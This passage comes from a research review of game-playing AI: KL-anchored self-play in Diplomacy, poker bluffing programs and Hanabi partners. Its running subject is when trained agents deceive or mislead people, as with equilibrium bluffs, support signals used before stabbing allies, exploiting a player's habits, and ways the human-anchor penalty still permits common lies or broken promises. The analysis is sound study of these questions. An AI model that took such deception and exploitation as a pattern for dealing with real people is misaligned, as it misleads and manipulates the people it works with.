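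RL-DiL-piKL builds this calculation into self-play. Its networks start as imitations of human players. On every turn of a training game, DiL-piKL computes a policy for all seven players, and the program picks orders using a λ drawn at random from the distribution. One network then learns to propose the orders that the calculation favoured, and another learns to predict the scores that follow. The next games use the improved networks, but the anchor policy stays fixed. All seven players are copies that keep learning, so this is self-play in the strict sense, with a penalty added.

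### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the KL divergence of piKL-Hedge's average policy from human play is at most D/λ, where D is the range of possible rewards. This holds for any number of players and any mix of interests, but the limit is often too loose to matter. In the deception example D is 1, so at λ = 0.2 the limit is 5. An agent that always deceived would have a divergence of log 20, or about 3, so the theorem doesn't rule out constant deception.

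The algorithms also have a no-regret guarantee. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have scored than the player did, where the score is reward minus penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues show that for every type λ, total regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, so average regret per round goes to zero whatever the other players do. The guarantee does not rule out lies that are profitable and common in human play, because they add no regret.

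The results are stronger in two-player zero-sum games. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that when both players use DiL-piKL, their policies converge to a unique equilibrium of the penalised game. For a single λ, Jacob and colleagues prove that neither player could gain more than λβ in the original game by changing strategy, where β is log(1/τ) and τ is the probability that people take their least common action. If people take that action once in 1,000 times, β is 6.9, and with λ = 0.01 the possible gain is at most 0.07 points. If people never take it, β is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the gain.

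These stronger results don't cover bargaining or Diplomacy with human partners. In those games, the players' combined behaviour converges only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria of the penalised game. In such an equilibrium, the players' actions may depend on one another, and no player gains by committing in advance to a single action. A game can have many of these equilibria, as the convention example shows at λ = 0.1. The theorems also take the values of positions as given, though in practice a neural network estimates them. And they concern players who all use the algorithm, so they don't establish that the human players resemble the anchor.

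### Rare is not the same as wrong

The penalty depends on how often people take an action and on nothing else about it. Whether the action deceives or harms another player affects the agent only through the reward.

If people tell a certain lie 40% of the time, and it is worth one point more than the truth, the agent tells it 99% of the time at λ = 0.2. A harmless but unfamiliar move might also be worth one point more than the usual one, but if people make it only once in 10,000 times, the agent makes it 1.5% of the time at the same λ. If people never make the move, τ(a) = 0 and the agent never makes it either, however useful it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a general property of the penalty.

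In Werewolf, for example, nearly every human werewolf denies being one, so the anchor favours denial and penalises confession. In bargaining, it puts little penalty on inflated opening demands, because people often make them. It might even discourage unusual candour, such as a message listing exactly what each side would gain from a deal, although many people would welcome one.

The penalty does remove some tricks. An agent that discovers a deception no person has used can't exploit it if the anchor gives that deception zero probability. If the probability is tiny, a strong penalty makes the deception unlikely. This helps protect against unfamiliar forms of manipulation. The lies that remain are familiar ones, which people may recognise more easily but have also had long practice at making convincing.

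How rare an action looks also depends on the imitation model's inputs. Suppose people attack a neighbour in 30% of positions of a certain kind, but in only 5% of those where they have just promised not to. A model that receives the board but not the messages will give the attack a 30% probability even after a promise. This removes most of the penalty for breaking the promise, even if nobody intended it to.

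The penalty's effect also depends on whose play the anchor model imitates. Bakhtin and colleagues trained theirs on about 46,000 online Diplomacy games, using only the moves of players in the top half of the ratings. If strong players break agreements more often than beginners do, the penalty will pull the agent toward the strong players' rate even when it plays a beginner.

### Reversing the penalty

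KL divergence is not symmetric, and some systems use KL(τ‖π) instead of KL(π‖τ). Jacob and colleagues point out that the tree search in programs like AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, implicitly uses KL(τ‖π). They chose KL(π‖τ) because it was easier to analyse and implement, and report that the exact form had not been critical for their purposes, which were playing well and predicting human moves. The direction could matter more for deception.

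The original penalty punishes an agent for doing what people don't do. The reversed one punishes it for failing to do what people do: as *TMPO* (2026) shows, the cost becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to anything the reference uses. Its best policy has only an implicit solution, as *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes. For actions that people sometimes take, it is

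π(a) = λτ(a) / (μ − Q(a)),

where one has to find the number μ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example of the honest move worth 5 and the deceptive move worth 6, the shares of deception are:

| λ | Penalty KL(π‖τ) | Penalty KL(τ‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 22.4% |
| 0.2 | 88.7% | 81.2% |

Which direction of the penalty preserves more honesty depends on its strength, λ. At λ = 1, the reversed penalty allows nearly twice as much deception as the original. When the penalty is weak, the reversed version preserves more honesty because it keeps the agent from giving up a common human habit altogether. At λ = 0.01, the agent still makes the honest move about 1% of the time, whereas under the original penalty it practically never does.

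The two penalties differ more on moves that people never make. If we add a third move, worth 7 points, that has zero probability under the anchor, the original penalty excludes it completely. At λ = 1, the reversed penalty lets the agent choose it 47.5% of the time, as often as the honest move. In work on language models, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) treats this freedom to explore as an advantage and reports that the reversed form performed better. In a game with people, the reversed penalty would allow a new move whether it was a helpful idea or an unfamiliar trick.

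Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested the reversed penalty on simulated driving in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. The agents had to reach a destination without crashing. The researchers trained an anchor on 30 minutes of human driving and applied the penalty during self-play. Among cars that replayed recorded human journeys, the agent caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for self-play without an anchor. It also kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions, while the unanchored agent cut in. This supports the claim that a little human data can steer self-play toward human conventions, but no live people took part and the recorded cars couldn't react.

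The same researchers also trained agents directly against the recordings, in effect using frozen partners. These agents caused even fewer collisions among the recorded cars (0.2% to 0.3%), but they had fitted closely to partners that never responded and did worse among copies of themselves (0.8% to 1.2%).

Another way to keep an agent near human play, used in some of the bargaining research, is to alternate between training updates that raise its reward and updates that make it better at predicting recorded human choices. This is closely related to the reversed penalty, because raising the probability of recorded actions reduces KL(τ‖π), averaged over the situations in the records. The balance between the two kinds of update takes the place of λ.

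The penalty and imitation updates restrain the agent in different situations. Cornelisse and colleagues computed their penalty in the situations that the agent itself reached, so it still applied in unfamiliar ones, although the imitation model's predictions may be unreliable there. Imitation updates correct the agent only in situations that appear in the records of human play. If a bargaining agent learns to repeat one demand twenty times, and no person in the records ever did so, the updates contain no example of what a person would say next. The agent may go back to speaking like a person at the start of each negotiation and still behave in its own way once the conversation no longer resembles the recorded ones.

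## Solved games and expert matches: bluffing in poker

The theory predicts that agents trained by self-play will bluff in two-player poker. In a small enough game, one can work out the exact bluffing rate on paper.

### Bluffing with three cards

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) analyses a game with only three cards, which later writers call the jack, queen and king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take a card. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (passes without betting). After a bet, the second player calls by matching it, or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may bet, and the first player must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A bet with the jack is a bluff, because the jack can win only if the other player folds.

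Suppose the first player bets and the second player holds the queen. The queen beats a jack and loses to a king. Calling risks one chip to win three, the two already in the pot and the one just bet. If a share q of the first player's bets are bluffs, a call earns on average

3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1,

which is zero when q = 1/4. If bluffs are rarer than that, the second player should fold every queen, and if they are more common, call with every queen. When exactly one bet in four is a bluff, the second player can't gain by doing either. A player who holds the queen knows that the other card is equally likely to be the jack or the king, so the first player reaches this ratio by betting jacks one third as often as kings.

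A similar calculation gives the second player's rate of calling with a queen. If the first player checks a jack, they lose one chip. If they bet it, they lose two chips when the second player has a king or calls with a queen, and win one when the second player folds a queen. Betting and checking have the same average result when the second player calls with a queen one time in three.

In the full solution, the first player may choose any bluffing rate α between 0 and 1/3, and the other probabilities follow from it:

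| Card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α; otherwise checks, then folds to a bet | Folds to a bet; after a check, bets 1/3 of the time |
| Queen | Checks; then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3 | Calls a bet 1/3 of the time; after a check, checks |
| King | Bets with probability 3α; otherwise checks, then calls a bet | Always bets or calls |

The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. This is easiest to confirm with α = 0. The first player then averages −1 with the jack against either the queen or the king; +2/3 with the queen against the jack and −4/3 against the king; and +4/3 with the king against the jack and +1 against the queen. The six deals are equally likely, and their mean is −1/18.

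When α = 0, the first player never bluffs, but still hides strength by never betting a king. The second player, however, must bluff with a third of jacks. The right amount of bluffing also depends on the stakes. Kuhn found that if a bet is twice the size of the opening stake, neither player bluffs.

An equilibrium bluff fits the definition of deception as behaviour selected for the false beliefs it causes, even though the opponent may know exactly how often it happens. An opponent holding the queen puts the chance that the bettor has the jack at 50% before the bet and 25% after it. The second estimate is correct on average, but whenever the bettor does have the jack, the bet has moved the opponent further from the truth. The bluff is useful only because this sometimes makes a better hand fold.

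### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Full-sized poker is too large to solve by hand. The main method for it is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, a kind of self-play that starts from random play. A common version works like this:

1. The program plays a hand against a copy of itself, using its current probabilities for each action.
2. It goes back over one player's decisions and works out what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because it knows how the copy would have replied.
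3. For each action, it subtracts the average earnings of the current strategy from what that action would have earned. The difference is the action's regret, and the program adds it to a running total.
4. At the next visit to the same decision, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.
5. It repeats this for both players over a very large number of hands, and averages the strategies it has used.

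Suppose the first player in Kuhn's game holds the jack and bets it half the time, while the copy holds the queen and calls half the time. Betting earns −0.5 on average and checking earns −1, so the current mixture earns −0.75. The regret for betting therefore rises by 0.25 and the regret for checking falls by 0.25. If these are the only totals so far, the program will bet the jack with certainty the next time it reaches this decision. The copy then does better by calling more often with the queen, so bluffing starts to lose money and the regret for betting falls again.

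The strategies may keep swinging like this, as they do in naive self-play, but their average converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

### Three programs and their human opponents

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones, with four rounds of betting. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) announced a practically perfect strategy for the two-player version with fixed bet sizes. The program, Cepheus, used CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). According to the extended version of the article (Bowling and colleagues, 2017), the game has about 319 trillion decision points, and the computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

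Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. The best possible opponent could win only 0.986 mbb more from Cepheus than from a perfect strategy. An opponent who played that well for 12 hours a day for 70 years couldn't reliably tell Cepheus from a perfect player.

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the game far larger. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, which played four specialists in the two-player game over 20 days in January 2017. It learned its basic strategy from self-play without human data, though the bet sizes it considered came mostly from earlier poker programs. During each hand, it also calculated a more detailed strategy for the later rounds.

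Its successor, Pluribus, plays at tables of six. Brown and Sandholm trained it by self-play, starting from random moves and using no human or earlier AI play, for about $144 of computing time (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019). With more than two players, neither CFR nor equilibrium play guarantees that Pluribus won't lose, so the matches are the main evidence that it plays well. In one format, one copy of Pluribus faced five professionals drawn from a pool of 13. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies. The copies couldn't deliberately coordinate against the human, because each played a fixed strategy and had no information about who its opponents were.

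| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Average win per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Visitors to a website | 3.56 million | 170 mbb |
| Libratus | Four professionals | 120,000 | 147 mbb |
| Pluribus, one copy | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 mbb (standard error 25) |
| Pluribus, five copies | One professional at a time | 10,000 | 32 mbb (standard error 15) |

The Cepheus figure comes from a very mixed group, most of whom didn't finish a single 100-hand match. Among regular visitors, the best fifth lost 87 mbb per hand. Both Pluribus margins were statistically significant, though less certain than the Libratus one. Pluribus's results were steady over the 10,000 hands against five professionals, which suggests that the players hadn't found an exploitable weakness.

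These results support the prediction that self-play agents will bluff in poker even against opponents who have time to study them. The professionals found weaknesses in Libratus, as expected of an approximate strategy. According to Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), the professionals had almost drawn level by the sixth day. They then tried reraising every hand, which they had reason to think would work, and lost heavily.

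### Bluffing at everyone, or at someone in particular

An equilibrium bluff does not depend on the habits of a particular opponent. Suppose the second player in Kuhn's game is too timid and folds every queen to a bet, but otherwise plays correctly. A first player who keeps to the equilibrium still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, because it bluffs at a rate that makes calling and folding a queen equally good. A first player who notices the timidity can bet every jack and check every king, and will then win 1/9 of a chip per hand. Estimating one person's habits and choosing the best response to them is called opponent modelling. It is risky, because if the timid player catches on and calls with every queen, the first player loses 7/18 of a chip per hand.

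An equilibrium player such as Cepheus can win far less from a flawed opponent than the best possible strategy would. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play older poker programs whose weaknesses they could measure exactly. The best possible opponent could have won 441 mbb per hand from Hyperborean, a 2009 program, but Cepheus won only 19. Equilibrium play still profits from errors. Cepheus won 225 mbb per hand from the weakest fifth of regular visitors, well over twice what it won from the strongest, without adjusting its play to their mistakes.

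Pluribus plays the same way against every opponent, however they have behaved. Before acting, it also works out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets don't reveal its cards. Libratus did adapt to its opponents to some extent. Each night it computed better replies to some of the opening-round bet sizes that the professionals, as a group, had used most. Brown and Sandholm intended this to repair Libratus's own strategy, and most of the repairs would work against any opponent. But some were computed as if the opponent would always use the new bet size, and Brown and Sandholm concede that this could be seen as "even exploitative". Libratus used those repairs only against players who chose that size most of the time.

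The professionals couldn't easily tell whether Libratus was fixing its own weaknesses or targeting theirs. Engadget reports that some thought it was playing differently against each of them, and others that it was adapting to their styles as they played. Libratus was doing neither. The players also lacked the statistics displays they use online, and Daniel McAulay said that without the numbers "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not". People can therefore feel singled out by an agent that isn't targeting them. They can also fail to notice when an agent is exploiting them, as the timid player in Kuhn's game might if he thought the exploiter was just getting good cards.

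Opponent modelling is an old idea in poker. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) describes earlier agents that learned to exploit opponents from limited data. Brown and Sandholm avoided opponent modelling for practical reasons. It leaves the agent open to exploitation in return, and in large games existing methods needed too many hands to compete with people at modelling opponents. Exploiting a person's habits would be more worthwhile for an agent that could learn them faster.

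### What the professionals said

Many of the players' comments were about strange bets. Libratus sometimes bet a tenth of the pot and sometimes twenty times the pot, sizes that poker books treat as mistakes. Dong Kim, who lost the least to it, said that people usually have one or two bet sizes, while Libratus mixed 10 or 15, some of them in situations where he hadn't thought they made sense (interview quoted in *Bot makes poker pros fold*, The Christian Science Monitor). Pluribus made donk bets, which open the betting in a round after the player only called in the previous one, far more often than professionals do. Michael Gagliano said that it made several plays "that humans simply are not making at all" (Facebook's announcement of Pluribus, 2019).

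These bets are unfamiliar, but people can interpret them without knowing a private code because their meaning depends on the chips at stake, which everyone can see. If the pot holds P chips and the final bet is b, a player who can beat only a bluff breaks even by calling when a share b/(P + 2b) of the bets are bluffs. That share is about 8% for a bet of a tenth of the pot and 49% for a bet of twenty times the pot, so an agent can bluff with nearly half of its bets of the larger size. A person can work this out at the table, but acting on it consistently over thousands of hands is much harder. Elias considered Pluribus's main strength to be its ability to mix its actions truly at random and do so consistently, which most people can't.

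The players mostly spoke of the programs' bluffing with respect. Jason Les, who played both programs, called Pluribus "an absolute monster bluffer" in an interview quoted by Synced (2019), and said it bluffed more efficiently than most humans. He also told Hernandez (2019) that playing it felt "very hopeless", but he was describing an opponent he couldn't beat. Neither he nor the others quoted in these reports accused the programs of treating them unfairly by bluffing.

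The players' comments are weak evidence about how people in general would react. Professionals bluff for a living, and these players had agreed to face a machine that would bluff back. Reporters and the programs' developers chose which remarks to publish, and none of these matches included a survey asking players whether they felt misled or used. Beginners might react worse to being bluffed. Still, the comments fit the finding that people accept negotiators' bluffs about which deals they would take far more readily than false statements of fact.

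Poker also lacks much of what people resent in other games. Players who bet make no promise about their later bets, so betting can't break a commitment. Facebook notes that poker offers little opportunity to communicate or collude. A program trained on poker learns to bet in ways that conceal its cards, but it never has to win someone's trust and then decide whether to betray it.

### Language models at the table

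Language models can now play poker without learning it by self-play. In January 2025, *PokerBench* found that leading models played far from optimally, though training on a set of optimal decisions improved smaller ones. By May 2026, *PokerSkill* reported expert-level play from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were given a library of written poker advice but no further training. Each model played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard, a program designed to play an equilibrium strategy. So a model that bluffs well may not have learned to by playing against copies of itself.

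Some models hardly bluff. *Skill Issue* (2026) tested small models on Kuhn's game in several languages. Gemma, a Google model, bet the king at least 92% of the time when it could, but bluffed at most 2.4% of the time. A player in either seat who bets nearly every king should also bet about a third of jacks. An opponent who noticed the pattern could fold every queen to Gemma's bets and lose almost nothing to bluffs. Gemma also bet the queen between 42% and 63% of the time, depending on the language, although the game's solution is to always check it. Its rare bluffing therefore looks more like weak play than a considered preference for honesty. Qwen3-4B played more aggressively, and its bluffing rate varied more between languages.

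Counting bluffs doesn't show whether a model meant to bluff. *Poker Arena* (2026) tries to separate deliberate bluffs from bad bets that look like bluffs. It counts any bet or raise after the first round as a bluff attempt if the model's hand has less than 35% equity (roughly, its chance of winning the pot). A second language model then reads the player's reasoning and judges whether the bluff was intentional. This judgement makes up 25% of the bluffing score, and the success of the bluffs makes up 40%. The method suits models that write out their reasoning. It couldn't judge intent in Pluribus, which wrote none, even though Pluribus's bluffs came from self-play and weren't accidental. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the bet.

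None of these studies trained a poker agent with a penalty for departing from human play, or compared such an agent with one trained by self-play alone. A penalty like this should discourage the bets that puzzled the professionals, such as those of twenty times the pot, much more than ordinary bluffs, because ordinary bluffs are common in human games.

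## Controlled training comparisons: Diplomacy without messages

In no-press Diplomacy, researchers have made the comparison that is missing from poker. They trained similar agents with and without a penalty for departing from how humans play, then let people play against some of them. Players in this version send no messages, so they can't lie in words, but they can still mislead one another through their orders.

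### Orders as signals

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how players communicate without messages. A player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, declare war by moving units to a border, or suggest a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland.

A support order helps militarily only if it matches the other player's order. An army in Marseille can support an army moving from Paris to Burgundy, but if the army in Paris goes anywhere else, the support achieves nothing. Allies who can't talk therefore need to guess each other's moves, which is easier if they share habits.

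Paquette and colleagues first trained a network called DipNet to imitate people, using a collection of more than 150,000 online games. They then continued its training by self-play, with the same network controlling all seven countries and no penalty for leaving human play. The two versions ended up about equally strong, but they cooperated differently. The researchers counted how often players supported someone else's unit, and how often that support made the difference between success and failure:

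| Players | Supports given to another player's unit | Share of those that decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People with private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| People without messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of people | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| The same network after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, the network offered help more often, but the help was about half as likely to matter. Paquette and colleagues conclude that its ability to coordinate support had deteriorated. The agents in these games were all copies of one another, so unfamiliar partners can't explain the decline. The network may instead have begun to use more supports purely as friendly signals, as people often do when they can't send messages, and the count doesn't separate these from failed attempts to help.

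### DORA with two players and with seven

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. It started with random networks and learned only from games against copies of itself. On each turn it shortlisted possible orders for every player, computed an approximate equilibrium among them, and used the result to improve its networks. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA also tried small changes to promising ones, looking for better options the network had not proposed.

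The researchers first tested DORA on a popular zero-sum, two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Five leading players, including the one ranked first on the website webDiplomacy, played 26 games against it after practicing as much as they wanted. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its random choices. It won all 13 of its games as Austria.

This fits the poker results, but DORA was still far from an unbeatable equilibrium strategy. A program trained specifically to beat a frozen copy of DORA won 90.5% of their games. An agent can therefore beat the best human players available and still have large weaknesses that they haven't found.

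When nobody wins the full seven-player game outright, each player's score is the square of their supply centre count divided by the sum of all players' squares. For example, if three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

The researchers had one agent play against six copies of another. Their main human-like opponent was SearchBot, which plans one turn ahead using networks trained on human games and was introduced in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020). They also trained DORA a second time from a different random start.

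| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among the human-like agents, while a human-like agent did terribly among DORAs. The last two rows help explain why. Each of the two DORAs failed among copies of the other, and a difference in skill is unlikely to explain this because both came from the same training method. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) suggest that the two had settled on incompatible equilibria.

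When two players want to attack a third, one has to attack and the other has to support, and either arrangement works if both expect it. Such choices come up across the whole map. Six copies that share an expectation will match their orders, while an outsider will support moves that nobody makes. Someone who had learned to cooperate with one DORA would probably have to start again with the other.

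Starting from human play helped. In one variant, the networks began as imitations of people, and a frozen imitation network also proposed the orders considered in training games. This agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. More self-play made it worse against human-like opponents, even though it still chose from orders a human might plausibly give. When the researchers let the proposal network learn too, the agent scored 20.5% at 100,000 updates, compared with 34.3% when that network was frozen.

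### Six ways to train an agent

The study that introduced Diplodocus, by Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), compared these methods with anchored self-play. The researchers retrained the older agents and added new ones, all with the same network architecture:

| Agent | Starting point | Training partners | Restraint toward human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Random networks | Live copies | None |
| DNVI | Imitation of people | Live copies | None |
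| DNVI-NPU | Imitation of people | Live copies | Frozen imitation proposes the orders |
| BRBot | Imitation of people | Frozen imitation of people | None on BRBot itself |
| Diplodocus-Low | Imitation of people | Live copies | Penalty with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | Imitation of people | Live copies | Penalty with λ of 0.01 or 0.1 |

"Low" and "High" refer only to the penalty during training. When the trained agents faced people, both chose their own orders with the same very weak penalty after the first turn. But Diplodocus-High's networks had learned from games in which everyone played more like a human.

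Comparing BRBot with Diplodocus-Low is the best way to see the effect of the training partner. Their training was the same except for the values of λ, and Diplodocus-Low's own penalty was often close to zero, like BRBot's. The main difference is that only Diplodocus-Low's partners learned. For the effect of anchoring, the best comparison is between DNVI and the two Diplodocus agents, although DNVI also used a different algorithm to compute equilibria. DORA differs from Diplodocus in its starting point, its algorithm and how it explores new orders, so a gap between them can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

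### Scores against programs and people

The researchers first tested each agent in games with a fixed group of eight other programs. They then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was an AI, but not which one. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, to discourage them from colluding.

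| Agent | Score among programs | Score among people (± standard error) | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3 | 32 |
| DNVI-NPU | 20% | Not entered | – |
| DNVI | 15% | Not entered | – |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of opponents and the country played. They cover the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games.

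In games against other programs, the penalty nearly doubled the score, from 15% for DNVI to 28% or 29% for Diplodocus. That test favours Diplodocus somewhat, because five of the eight baseline programs were also anchored to human play. The people in the tournament had no such built-in similarity to Diplodocus, but DNVI didn't play them, so there is no direct test with people of what the penalty adds to an agent that starts from human data.

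Diplodocus-High's 14-point lead over DORA in the tournament is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. Its 4-point lead over BRBot is smaller than its standard error of almost 6 points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone doesn't clearly separate the two agents. Training against a frozen imitation of people may therefore produce an agent that scores nearly as well against real people as one trained by anchored self-play.

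DORA's score of about 13% matched that of the average human seat across the tournament. Both were below an even share of the points because the other three agents took more than theirs. The same method had produced an agent that beat leading experts in the two-player game, but it produced an average player in this game, which requires allies.

### Drifting away from human play

Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked how human-like the agents remained during training. They checked how often each agent's most likely order matched the person's in about 630 human games that the imitation model had not seen. DORA and DNVI moved away from human play as training went on, but Diplodocus-High kept predicting people's orders well while its score rose.

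DNVI and Diplodocus both started as imitations of people, so starting that way isn't enough to keep an agent human-like. Staying close to human play also doesn't necessarily make an agent weaker. Good players plan ahead, which a pure imitation does badly. In chess, Jacob and colleagues took an imitation of players rated about 1900, which predicted 53.2% of their moves. When they added planning that stayed close to the imitation, accuracy rose to 54.3% and the program became much stronger.

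Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) also used an anchored equilibrium in *DipLLM*. They calculated it from games between DipNet agents and fine-tuned a language model toward it. In no-press games against other programs, the model outperformed Cicero, Meta's agent for Diplomacy with messages, using 1.5% as much training data. The tournament with Diplodocus remains more informative about manipulation, because people played in it and experts commented on the play.

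### What three experts thought

Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to review games from the tournament. Each expert received seven games by each of the four agents, one for every country, with labels that hid which agent was which. No two experts reviewed the same games. They described how well the agents cooperated, and said which one they would most like to cooperate with:

| Agent | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
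|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Tries, but misjudges people | Poor | Middling to poor |
| BRBot | Able, but signals too much | Poor | Poor |
| Diplodocus-High | Low | Very strong in one game, self-defeating in others | Good |
| Diplodocus-Low | Pretty good | Poor | Good |
| **Preferred partner** | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts thought DORA played badly. Expert 1 wrote that it "doesn't seem to understand or account for vindictiveness", and pointed to a game in which DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Expert 3 complained that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Expert 2 thought it invited defeat by picking fights it couldn't win.

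Self-play would explain why DORA fails to account for revenge. When DORA attacks a copy of itself, the copy still chooses the orders it expects to earn the most points, so DORA never trained with anyone who would give up points to punish it. People do this in Diplomacy, much as they reject insulting offers in the ultimatum game. The experts found DORA's attacks foolish, but none of them called it dishonest.

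Expert 1's remarks about BRBot came closest to an accusation of manipulation. The expert found it "hyperactively trying to coordinate" and said that it made friendly signals toward every other country at once. Other players can't identify an agent's real ally from such signals, and the expert thought they made BRBot seem "a little duplicitous", especially because it would still stab (attack an ally) when it had the chance.

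BRBot's training may explain this. The imitation of people takes the previous turn's orders as input, so it may have learned that a player who has just received support is less likely to attack. BRBot could use this on all six neighbours, turn after turn, because its frozen partners could not learn to discount its support. Expert 1's remark therefore fits the prediction that training against a frozen imitation produces more deception than training against copies that keep learning.

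The other two experts saw the same habit differently. The support orders seemed random to Expert 2. Expert 3 called many of them nonsensical and said that BRBot nearly always gave the other player the upper hand, and sometimes seemed to invite that player to take BRBot's supply centres. A deceptive player would be unlikely to do this on purpose. BRBot may have overfitted to quirks of the imitation model that real people don't share, a problem that Bakhtin and colleagues also mention. Its signals could have been deceptive in some games and useless in others.

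The experts viewed the anchored agents more favourably, but their opinions were inconsistent. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-High the most human-like of the four, "a boring human", but also said it was "very much in it for itself" and would probably be unpleasant to play against. Expert 2 admired the same agent for leaving weak allies alone when it could easily have betrayed them. Expert 3 found it good at forming alliances but thought it would be frustrating as an enemy, because it kept pursuing the alliance it wanted even after the other player had refused.

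### How much three opinions can show

All three experts preferred an anchored agent as a partner. If each had picked one of the four agents at random, the chance of this result would have been one in eight. Each expert also chose their preferred partner as the strongest agent, so they may have wanted a capable partner more than a trustworthy one.

Their comments support this reading and suggest that people can want to play Diplomacy with an opponent because they expect to take advantage of it. Expert 1 liked Diplodocus-Low partly because its reasons for changing alliances were predictable, which "potentially" made it exploitable. The expert would also have loved to play in a game with DORA, because its mistakes would make an outright win much more likely.

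The experts' ratings also differed widely. Expert 1 rated Diplodocus-Low's strength as exceptional, while Expert 2 rated it very weak. Luck can matter a lot over seven games, and the two experts had read none of the same games, so we can't tell whether they judged the agent differently or it played better in the games Expert 1 read.

The experts also read records of games that other people had played. A player whose ally has just taken two of their cities may judge the move more harshly than someone who reads about it later. The questions covered strength, cooperation and resemblance to humans, but not deception. Expert 1's remark about duplicity is more interesting because it was unprompted, but the others' silence doesn't mean that they considered BRBot honest.

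The reviews are good evidence that skilled players notice differences in how these agents treat others, and that at least one reader saw bad faith in an agent trained against a frozen partner. They can't establish how often people would feel manipulated, or by which agent most. To find that out, the researchers would have had to ask the six people at each table. They also didn't report how often each agent attacked a player it had recently supported.

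### Hanabi, where nobody has a reason to lie

In the card game Hanabi, people have complained about AI partners that couldn't have been trying to deceive them. Players work together to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in ascending order. They see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. Both partners get the same score, up to 25, so neither can gain by misleading the other.

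Self-play produces private codes in Hanabi as well. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that agents from separate training runs scored only slightly more than zero when paired with one another. Other-Play is meant to prevent this by shuffling the colours between the agent and its copy during training, so that a code based on a particular colour no longer works. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), people scored significantly higher with an Other-Play agent (15.8 points on average) than with one trained by ordinary self-play (9.2), although each agent scored about 24 with its own copy.

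For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The participants didn't know which partner was which. Their scores with the two didn't differ significantly, but they clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and considered it more reliable.

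One participant said of the learned agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Another comment was "At this point, I don't know what the point is". Some participants reported that playing with it took little mental effort, often because they had given up trying to work with it.

Three participants each scored well with Other-Play, reaching 24 points in a game, but still stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot. In a larger experiment with 241 people, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) again found that a team's score only weakly predicted whether people liked their AI partner.

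So people can distrust an agent that is helping them just because they don't understand what it is doing. If the participant whose hints were wasted had been bargaining with the agent instead, they might have thought it was acting in bad faith.

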